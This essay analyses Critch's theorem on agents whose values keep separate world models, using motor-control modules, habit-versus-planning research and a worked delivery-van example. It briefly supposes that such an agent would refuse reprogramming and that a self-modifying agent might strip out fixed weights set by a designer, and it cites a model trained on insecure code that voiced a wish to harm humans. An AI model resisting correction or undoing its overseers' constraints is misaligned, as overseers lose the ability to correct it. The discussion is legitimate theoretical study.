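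The model averages the controllers' commands, weighted by their responsibilities. This works for lifting because a force halfway between those suited to light and heavy objects often suits an object of medium weight, and the model handled new objects that fell between the ones it had learned. Averaging would work badly for Desai and colleagues' agent, since a path halfway between two goals may reach neither. Critch's rule doesn't average actions, so it can choose one goal even when the weights are close.

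Haruno and colleagues also describe a version in which the right module can change at each step with some probability. If that probability is 5 per cent and there are two modules, neither can begin a step with a responsibility below 0.05, however badly it has predicted. Even a module that assigned zero probability to what just happened could regain responsibility. In the mixture problem, this would mean that the imaginary coin might be tossed again at every step. Critch's coin is tossed only once, so Principal 1 could never recover from the slip.

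As biological evidence, Doya and colleagues cite brain scans of people learning to use a new tool. A large area of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, was active at first, but only a smaller area was active after long training. They suggest that many modules compete to learn a new task until a few specialise in it. The scans fit this account, but they don't show that prediction errors decide which modules win.

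### When the goal changes but the physics doesn't

A later test of the 2002 system shows a limit of predictive accuracy. In *MOSAIC for Multiple-Reward Environments* (2012), Sugimoto, Haruno and colleagues used a pendulum whose reward was highest when it leaned left in some blocks of trials and right in others. In some blocks a simulated wind also pushed the pendulum down. The system received no information about which conditions applied.

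They compared three systems: an ordinary learner that has a single controller, the 2002 system, and a new design called MOSAIC-MR. The table gives each system's average score over ten runs after training.

| Conditions | Single controller | 2002 system | MOSAIC-MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left is best, no wind | 2.7 | −2.8 | 7.4 |
| Right is best, no wind | 1.1 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| Left is best, wind | −0.6 | −1.3 | 5.7 |
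| Right is best, wind | −0.8 | −0.4 | 6.0 |

Without wind, the 2002 system did well when the right side was best, but did worse than the single controller when the left side was best. It could detect wind because wind changes how the pendulum moves. But moving the reward to the other side doesn't change the physics, so it gives no module an advantage in prediction. The system therefore used the same module for both goals, and that module learned to achieve only one of them.

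No observation can shift control between the two goals, just as none could shift it between the tomato and bean values when they shared one world model.

MOSAIC-MR avoids this problem by predicting the reward as well. It has one set of modules for the physics, another for the current reward, and a third made up of controllers. Each controller's responsibility depends on how well it predicts its own future reward. After 19 blocks, each of the four controllers was mainly responsible for one combination of goal and wind, with an average responsibility of about 0.95. The controllers now differed in both the physics and the goals they suited, which makes this a closer parallel to Critch's principals than the hunter is.

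A controller still gains influence for a different reason than Alice does in Critch's theorem. When the left side becomes the best, the left-leaning controller gains control because its forecasts of reward start to come true, which means it has correctly identified what the experimenters are now rewarding. In the theorem, no observation can show that Alice's goal is the right one. A red cake confirms her belief about the colour, and the agent favours her goal because the deal requires it.

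The coin in the mixture problem has a real counterpart for this pendulum, because something outside the system has determined which reward applies.

Sugimoto and colleagues also tried a task with two agents. One was too weak to swing the pendulum up alone and switched sides when it grew tired. The other had to infer which side its partner wanted and help. In calm conditions, MOSAIC-MR scored about 7.3 for both sides, while the 2002 system scored 5.4 for one and 2.9 for the other. The helper changed its goal when its partner did, which is a reasonable way to serve one party whose wishes change, but the result is little evidence of how to serve two parties who want different things.

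Controllers also kept their skills after losing control. After 20 blocks without wind, MOSAIC-MR scored 3.1 and 3.9 in the wind, compared with 3.2 and 4.1 before the break, a difference that was not statistically significant. A controller's responsibility limits how much it learns, so the controllers that handled the wind had hardly changed during the calm blocks.

### Habit and planning in the brain

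Research on human decisions describes a similar competition between two ways of learning. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* explains that a goal-directed or *model-based* system learns what leads to what and plans ahead, while a habitual or *model-free* system learns by trial and error how good each action has been and repeats the best one. On the way to work, the first system uses a mental map, while the second turns left at the bakery because that has always worked. They usually choose the same route, but they can differ when the road beyond the bakery is closed.

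In 2014 the neuroscientists Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty proposed that the brain gives more control to whichever system has been more reliable. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* sets out a model of this kind, which estimates each system's uncertainty from its past errors. For the model-based system, these are *state prediction errors*, which measure how far off its predictions of where an action would lead were. For the model-free system, they are *reward prediction errors*, the differences between the reward it predicted and the reward it got.

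The brain model's comparison differs somewhat from Critch's. His likelihood ratio requires two probabilities for the same observation, but a habit doesn't include a forecast of where the road will lead. The brain model therefore has to compare one system's errors in predicting places with the other's errors in predicting rewards, and the result depends on how it puts the two kinds of error on a common scale.

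Brain scans give this account some support. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* reports scans of 28 people in which state prediction errors correlated with activity in the insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, while reward prediction errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* examined how people choose between learning from others and learning from their own experience. Part of the right prefrontal cortex was active in this arbitration too, and overlapped with the area where Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty had found signals of reliability. So the brain may use some of the same mechanisms to decide which source to trust in both cases.

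Scans show only that brain activity rises and falls with quantities in the model, so disrupting a brain area is a stronger test. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) found that people relied more on the model-free system when the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was disrupted. Disrupting the left side impaired model-based performance only in people with low working memory. This shows that the area helps maintain the balance between the two systems, but it doesn't prove that the brain was comparing their reliability, because planning itself may depend on the area.

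Research on monkeys comes closer to the comparison between predictors. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* reanalysed the choices of monkeys that could learn either which picture or which action brought a reward. The two kinds of learning competed for control of the monkeys' choices, a process called arbitration. Damage to the amygdala reduced the initial weight in this arbitration, and monkeys with the damage shifted towards the correct kind of learning no faster than they shifted away from it. However, both kinds of learning were directed at the same reward.

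However, habit and planning can serve different goals for a while. Someone who gave up sugar yesterday plans to drink their tea without it, while the habit still assigns sugar the value it had last week. If planning becomes unreliable, perhaps in an unfamiliar kitchen, control may pass to the habit, and the person adds sugar. Here a failure of prediction reduces the influence of a goal, as in Critch's theorem. But the habit has not won a bet, since it has no information about the kitchen, and the value it assigns to sugar will fall if sweet tea stops being rewarding.

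## How would an agent's values change if it followed this rule?

Suppose an agent's internal values have separate world models and its behaviour is ex ante Pareto optimal for those values, as the theorem requires. Nobody has observed such an agent, so the numbers and conclusions below are deductions from the theorem.

The goal of each value stays the same, so valuing tomatoes never turns into valuing beans. Only the priority of each goal can change, and facts unrelated to any of the goals can change it. Rain in a distant town could decide who got the cake. Such a fact has wider effects inside a single agent, because a value's weight applies to every choice that affects that value. Suppose someone's wish to be generous and wish to be rich came with different forecasts of football results. If the forecasts that came with the wish to be generous were worse, the person would gradually give less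 to charity.

### A month without accidents

Suppose an agent drives a delivery van and has two values, caution and punctuality. Caution's model puts the chance of an accident on the route on any given day at 10 per cent. Punctuality's model puts it at 1 per cent, which is right. The accidents involve other vehicles, and the agent's driving doesn't affect how often they happen. Both models treat the days as independent, and the two values start with equal weights.

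A quiet day multiplies caution's odds by 0.90/0.99, or 10/11. An accident multiplies them by 0.10/0.01, or 10.

| Record so far | Odds, caution to punctuality | Caution's current weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 quiet days | 0.39 to 1 | 28% |
| 20 quiet days | 0.15 to 1 | 13% |
| 30 quiet days | 0.057 to 1 | 5% |
| Then an accident | 0.57 to 1 | 36% |
| Then 10 more quiet days | 0.22 to 1 | 18% |

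When the true accident rate is 1 per cent a day, the chance of 30 days without an accident is 74 per cent, so this month is not unusual. Caution's model gave it only a 4 per cent chance. The model predicted about three accidents, and three accidents would have put the odds at 76 to 1 in caution's favour.

One accident restores the weight that caution loses over about 24 quiet days. Caution therefore gains weight in the long run only if accidents happen on more than about 4 per cent of days. At the true rate, a typical 100 days contains one accident and leaves caution with less than 0.1 per cent of the weight.

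On the 31st day, the van has to pass a school. Both models make the same predictions about the danger there and the effect of each speed. Driving slowly scores 10 for caution and 0 for punctuality, driving fast scores the reverse, and a medium speed scores 7 for each. The agent drives slowly if caution's weight is above 0.7, fast if it is below 0.3, and at medium speed in between. It would have chosen medium speed on the first day, but after the quiet month it drives fast.

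Someone who had only learned that accidents are rare might also drop some precautions, but would still slow down in a place they knew to be dangerous. The van's agent speeds up at the school even though it saw nothing about the school during the month.

### One plan throughout

In the mixture problem, the agent has not changed its mind about what matters, though it seems to have. Before the first day, it could have written down how it would drive at the school after every possible month: fast after no accidents, at medium speed after one, and slowly after two or more. Its driving on the 31st day follows that plan.

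*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) describes the standard theory of rational choice, in which learning changes an agent's probabilities but never its utilities. The van's agent fits this theory if we count the imaginary coin as one of the facts it is unsure about. Its utility function is always "avoid harm if the coin landed heads, be punctual if it landed tails", and the quiet month only raises the probability it gives to tails. Because it maximises this function consistently, nobody can lead it through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off by that function.

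The agent has a reason to let observations change its weights, whereas an agent with a single goal normally has a reason to resist any change to that goal. Using each value's own forecasts, the plan for the school is worth 9.2 for caution and 9.0 for punctuality, compared with 7 each if the weights stayed equal. The agent also has a reason to refuse a reprogramming that cut caution's weight to 5 per cent before the month began, because that would change its behaviour without giving it any information about the coin.

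An outsider who studied the agent's choices could not tell its beliefs from its values, because the choices depend only on products of weight, probability and utility. On the first day, caution's utility is multiplied by 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 if there is an accident and by 0.45 if there isn't, while punctuality's is multiplied by 0.005 and 0.495. Two observers could give different accounts that predict the same choices. One might conclude that the agent puts the chance of an accident at 5.5 per cent and cares more about harm after an accident. The other might conclude that it puts the chance at 50 per cent but thinks everything matters 17 times as much on days without an accident.

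Dietrich mentions the general difficulty that choices no longer reveal beliefs once the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world. Lee and colleagues define subagents so that their beliefs and values are inseparable. In the van example, each value has a separate forecast and goal, which become entangled only when the agent combines them.

### Would this feel like discovering a moral truth?

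Critch suggests taking the imaginary coin more seriously, by treating the weights as the agent's degrees of belief about which utility function is the correct one to pursue. The agent would then revise them by Bayes' rule, like any other belief. Critch notes that many people feel moral questions have objective answers that they can find by observing the world. Someone who roughly follows a Pareto optimal policy for several outlooks might experience a shift towards one utility function as "finding an answer" to a moral question.

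In the van example, the weight on caution jumps from 5 to 36 per cent in a day when an accident follows the quiet month. A person in that position might say they had suddenly realised that safety matters more than they had thought, without noticing that one of their forecasts had just come true. Critch offers this only as an interpretation and gives no psychological evidence for it.

He also gives the objection that the coin mixes "is" with "ought". A record of accidents can show how often they happen, but not how much harm matters compared with lateness.

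If the two forecasts had been swapped, with 1 per cent for caution's model and 10 per cent for punctuality's, the same 30 quiet days would have raised caution's weight to 95 per cent. A quiet month can't be evidence both that harm matters less than punctuality and that it matters more. Whether caution gains or loses weight depends entirely on which forecast was paired with which goal.

Sometimes that attachment is not accidental. Suppose a holy book predicts the Four Horsemen of Critch's example and also commands its readers to give away their wealth. If the Horsemen appear, a reader has some reason to take the commandment more seriously, because the author evidently knew things other people didn't. But this reader already believes that good prophets are better guides to morality, and could believe it with a single world model. Under the theorem, the weights shift even if everyone involved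 thinks the forecasts and the goals are unrelated.

### A good goal with a poor model

An accurate forecast is no evidence that the goal attached to it is good. The rule may even systematically disadvantage some good goals. A wish to manipulate people tends to come with a detailed model of how they behave, because manipulation fails without one, while a wish to be kind to them can succeed with a cruder model. If the rule compares the two on how well they predict what people will do, the wish to manipulate gains influence.

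The rule would also put cautious values at a disadvantage. A smoke alarm that goes off too often is a poor forecaster of fires, but it may be a good alarm, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed fire. A protective value could reasonably tend to overestimate danger for the same reason. But the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how much harm each kind of error does, so every false alarm reduces such a value's weight by the same proportion, however bad a missed danger would be.

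Acting on a value with a poor model also serves that value's goal badly, which is a reason to improve the model rather than reduce the value's influence. On an ordinary road, for example, precautions against accidents that hardly ever happen help nobody. The rule leaves caution with its original model and reduces caution's influence even where that model is right, as at the school.

A value loses less weight if its model learns from experience. Suppose caution's model starts with a forecast of 10 per cent but learns as if it had already seen ten days with one accident. After the quiet month, its forecast has fallen to 2.5 per cent, and caution keeps 24 per cent of the weight instead of 5 per cent. That is still below the 30 per cent needed for the van to drive at medium speed past the school.

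Critch told Filan that he hoped the world would not lock itself into an arrangement that disenfranchised huge numbers of people or "different value systems". He was talking about who has a say in what AI does, but a composite agent's values could lose their influence in the same way.

### Ways to protect a value

If both values used one world model, no observation could favour either of them. Dietrich proves that there is only one way to compute this shared forecast from the parts' beliefs if the combined agent must update by Bayes' rule, respond continuously to changes in its parts' preferences, and follow its parts' agreement at least when they share all their beliefs. Such an agent takes a weighted sum of its parts' utilities and a weighted geometric average of their probabilities. The weights may depend on what the parts value but not on what they believe, so evidence about accidents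 can't reduce caution's priority.

With equal weights, the geometric average of 10 and 1 per cent is about 3.2 per cent. It stays there after the quiet month, because a quiet day doesn't change either of the original models' forecasts. Caution keeps its priority, but the forecast is still about three times too high.

The values may not need to share a whole model for their weights to stay fixed. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) studies people who begin by agreeing about a set of propositions, their common ground, and gives conditions under which their pooled beliefs update consistently if all new information falls within that set. Similarly, the weights in Critch's theorem stay fixed if the values disagree only about things the agent will never observe.

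Another option is to use the two models' prediction scores only to improve the forecast. The agent still applies Bayes' rule to the models, but it uses the resulting forecast to judge what is good for both values. Its forecast starts at 5.5 per cent and falls to 1.5 per cent after the quiet month. This option breaks both halves of the theorem's rule, because the agent keeps the values' priorities equal and no longer judges caution's interests by caution's own model. The option fits what Critch said in the interview, that a system should leave preferences as they are or try not to disturb them, whereas people can update their beliefs by sharing information.

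A designer could also set a minimum weight. Suppose the agent keeps the full record but gives caution a weight of at least 35 per cent when it acts. The van then passes the school at medium speed after a quiet month. A minimum of 20 per cent would make no difference there, because the agent drives fast whenever caution's weight is below 30 per cent.

To compare these remedies, suppose the agent can also take a precaution on ordinary roads. It prevents 100 units of harm to caution on a day with an accident and causes a loss of 2 units to punctuality every day. All four agents in the table take this precaution on the first day. The last column scores each agent's plan for the school by each value's original forecasts, with caution's score first.

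| | Precaution after 30 quiet days? | Speed past the school after 30 quiet days | Value of the plan for the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch's rule | No | Fast | 9.2, 9.0 |
| Shared geometric average | Yes | Medium | 7, 7 |
| Scored forecasts, equal priorities | No | Medium | 7, 7 |
| Minimum weight of 35% for caution | Yes | Medium | 9.4, 6.7 |

The agent with scored forecasts behaves most like a sensible person. It learns that the roads are safe enough for it to skip the precaution there, but it still takes care at the school.

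None of the three remedies is Pareto optimal by the values' original forecasts. With the minimum weight, only punctuality does worse than under Critch's rule. Caution can still win its bet after two accidents but can no longer lose it after none, so punctuality gets too little in return. By its own forecasts, punctuality would do better than this if the van always passed the school at medium speed. A plan to drive slowly after any accident and fast after none would be better for both values than the minimum weight, worth 9.6 to caution and 7.4 to punctuality.

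### Does the lost value matter?

The other two remedies reduce each value's expected benefit at the school, under the beliefs assigned to it, by about 2 units. But the benefits expected under Critch's rule could never both have occurred, because they add up to 18.2 and no speed is worth more than 14 in total. At the true accident rate, the plan under Critch's rule is worth an average of 1.9 to caution and 9.0 to punctuality, or 10.9 in total, while always driving at medium speed is worth 14. The agreement to let the weights move is therefore a case of spurious unanimity.

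When the parties are people, they still have good reason to honour such an agreement, because they consented to it and might fight without it. Both reasons are weaker inside one agent, because a value such as caution can't consent to an agreement or leave to act on its own. A designer, or a person reflecting on their own values, would therefore lose little that matters by refusing to settle these bets.

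The loss may matter more for whether the remedy lasts. If the values keep separate models, the theorem's plan is still better than fixed weights for each value by its own model's forecasts. An agent that can modify itself might then remove the fixed weights, for the same reason that Wentworth expects an agent to commit to trades that all its parts favour. Scoring has this weakness at the start, because each value's model implies that the record will favour that model. A shared model avoids the problem, because fixed weights are then ex ante Pareto optimal by its forecasts and neither value has anything to gain from a bet.

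Sharing a model also has a drawback, because a mistake in it affects every value at once. An agent whose caution relied on a separate model of the world might notice a danger that the shared model leaves out.

### What would count as evidence in a trained system?

Reward changes what trained systems pursue, so a change in priorities during training would not be enough to show this effect. An experimenter would first need a system with two identifiable values, each paired with its own predictive model. The two models should give different forecasts of some event that is irrelevant to both values. The experimenter would then stop all training and reward, show the system a record of what happened, and give it a choice like the one at the school, where both models predict the same consequences.

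If the system settles bets, its choices should move towards the goal of the better predictor. If one model gave the observed record ten times the probability that the other did, the weight on its goal relative to the other goal should increase tenfold, whether the record concerns accidents, rain or football. A change in weight often leaves a given choice the same, so the experimenter would have to vary the payoffs to find the rate at which the system trades one goal for the other.

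The most important control would be a second system with the forecasts swapped. The same record should move its priorities in the opposite direction. If a quiet month makes both systems bolder, they have probably just learned to associate quiet records with boldness, perhaps because earlier training rewarded it.

Some recent work on language models partly resembles this test. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes models trained only to predict text as mixtures over the states of possible authors, including their beliefs and goals. Such a model's inferences from a text therefore combine facts and aims, as Critch's coin does.

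*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that training an AI assistant on an answer makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Among the results it discusses, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, and a model trained to write insecure code expressed a desire to harm humans. Narrow evidence can thus shift a whole set of beliefs and goals. But these shifts came from training, and the evidence was about what sort of character would give such answers, not whose forecasts had come true.

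Similar shifts happen without training. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model read a growing list of first-person statements from one character. Its internal state came to match that character over the others, with a score that reached 0.96 on average, where 1 is a complete match. Nobody knows what probabilities the model gave the characters beforehand, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the shift was as large as Bayes' rule requires.

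In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model processed text written in a particular role while its instructions described an ordinary helpful assistant. At first, the model predicted the text much less accurately than it did under the right instructions, but the gap narrowed as the text went on. One speculative explanation in the paper is that the model was updating from the assistant towards the role.

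In both experiments, the text favoured a character because it was the sort of thing that character would write. If bets were being settled, a neutral log of 30 quiet days would make a system less willing to slow down for a school, because its cautious side had predicted accidents. Neither experiment shows this effect. Even if a language model did respond to the log this way, it might only have inferred that the log's author was bold, so the experiment would still need to include the system with swapped forecasts.
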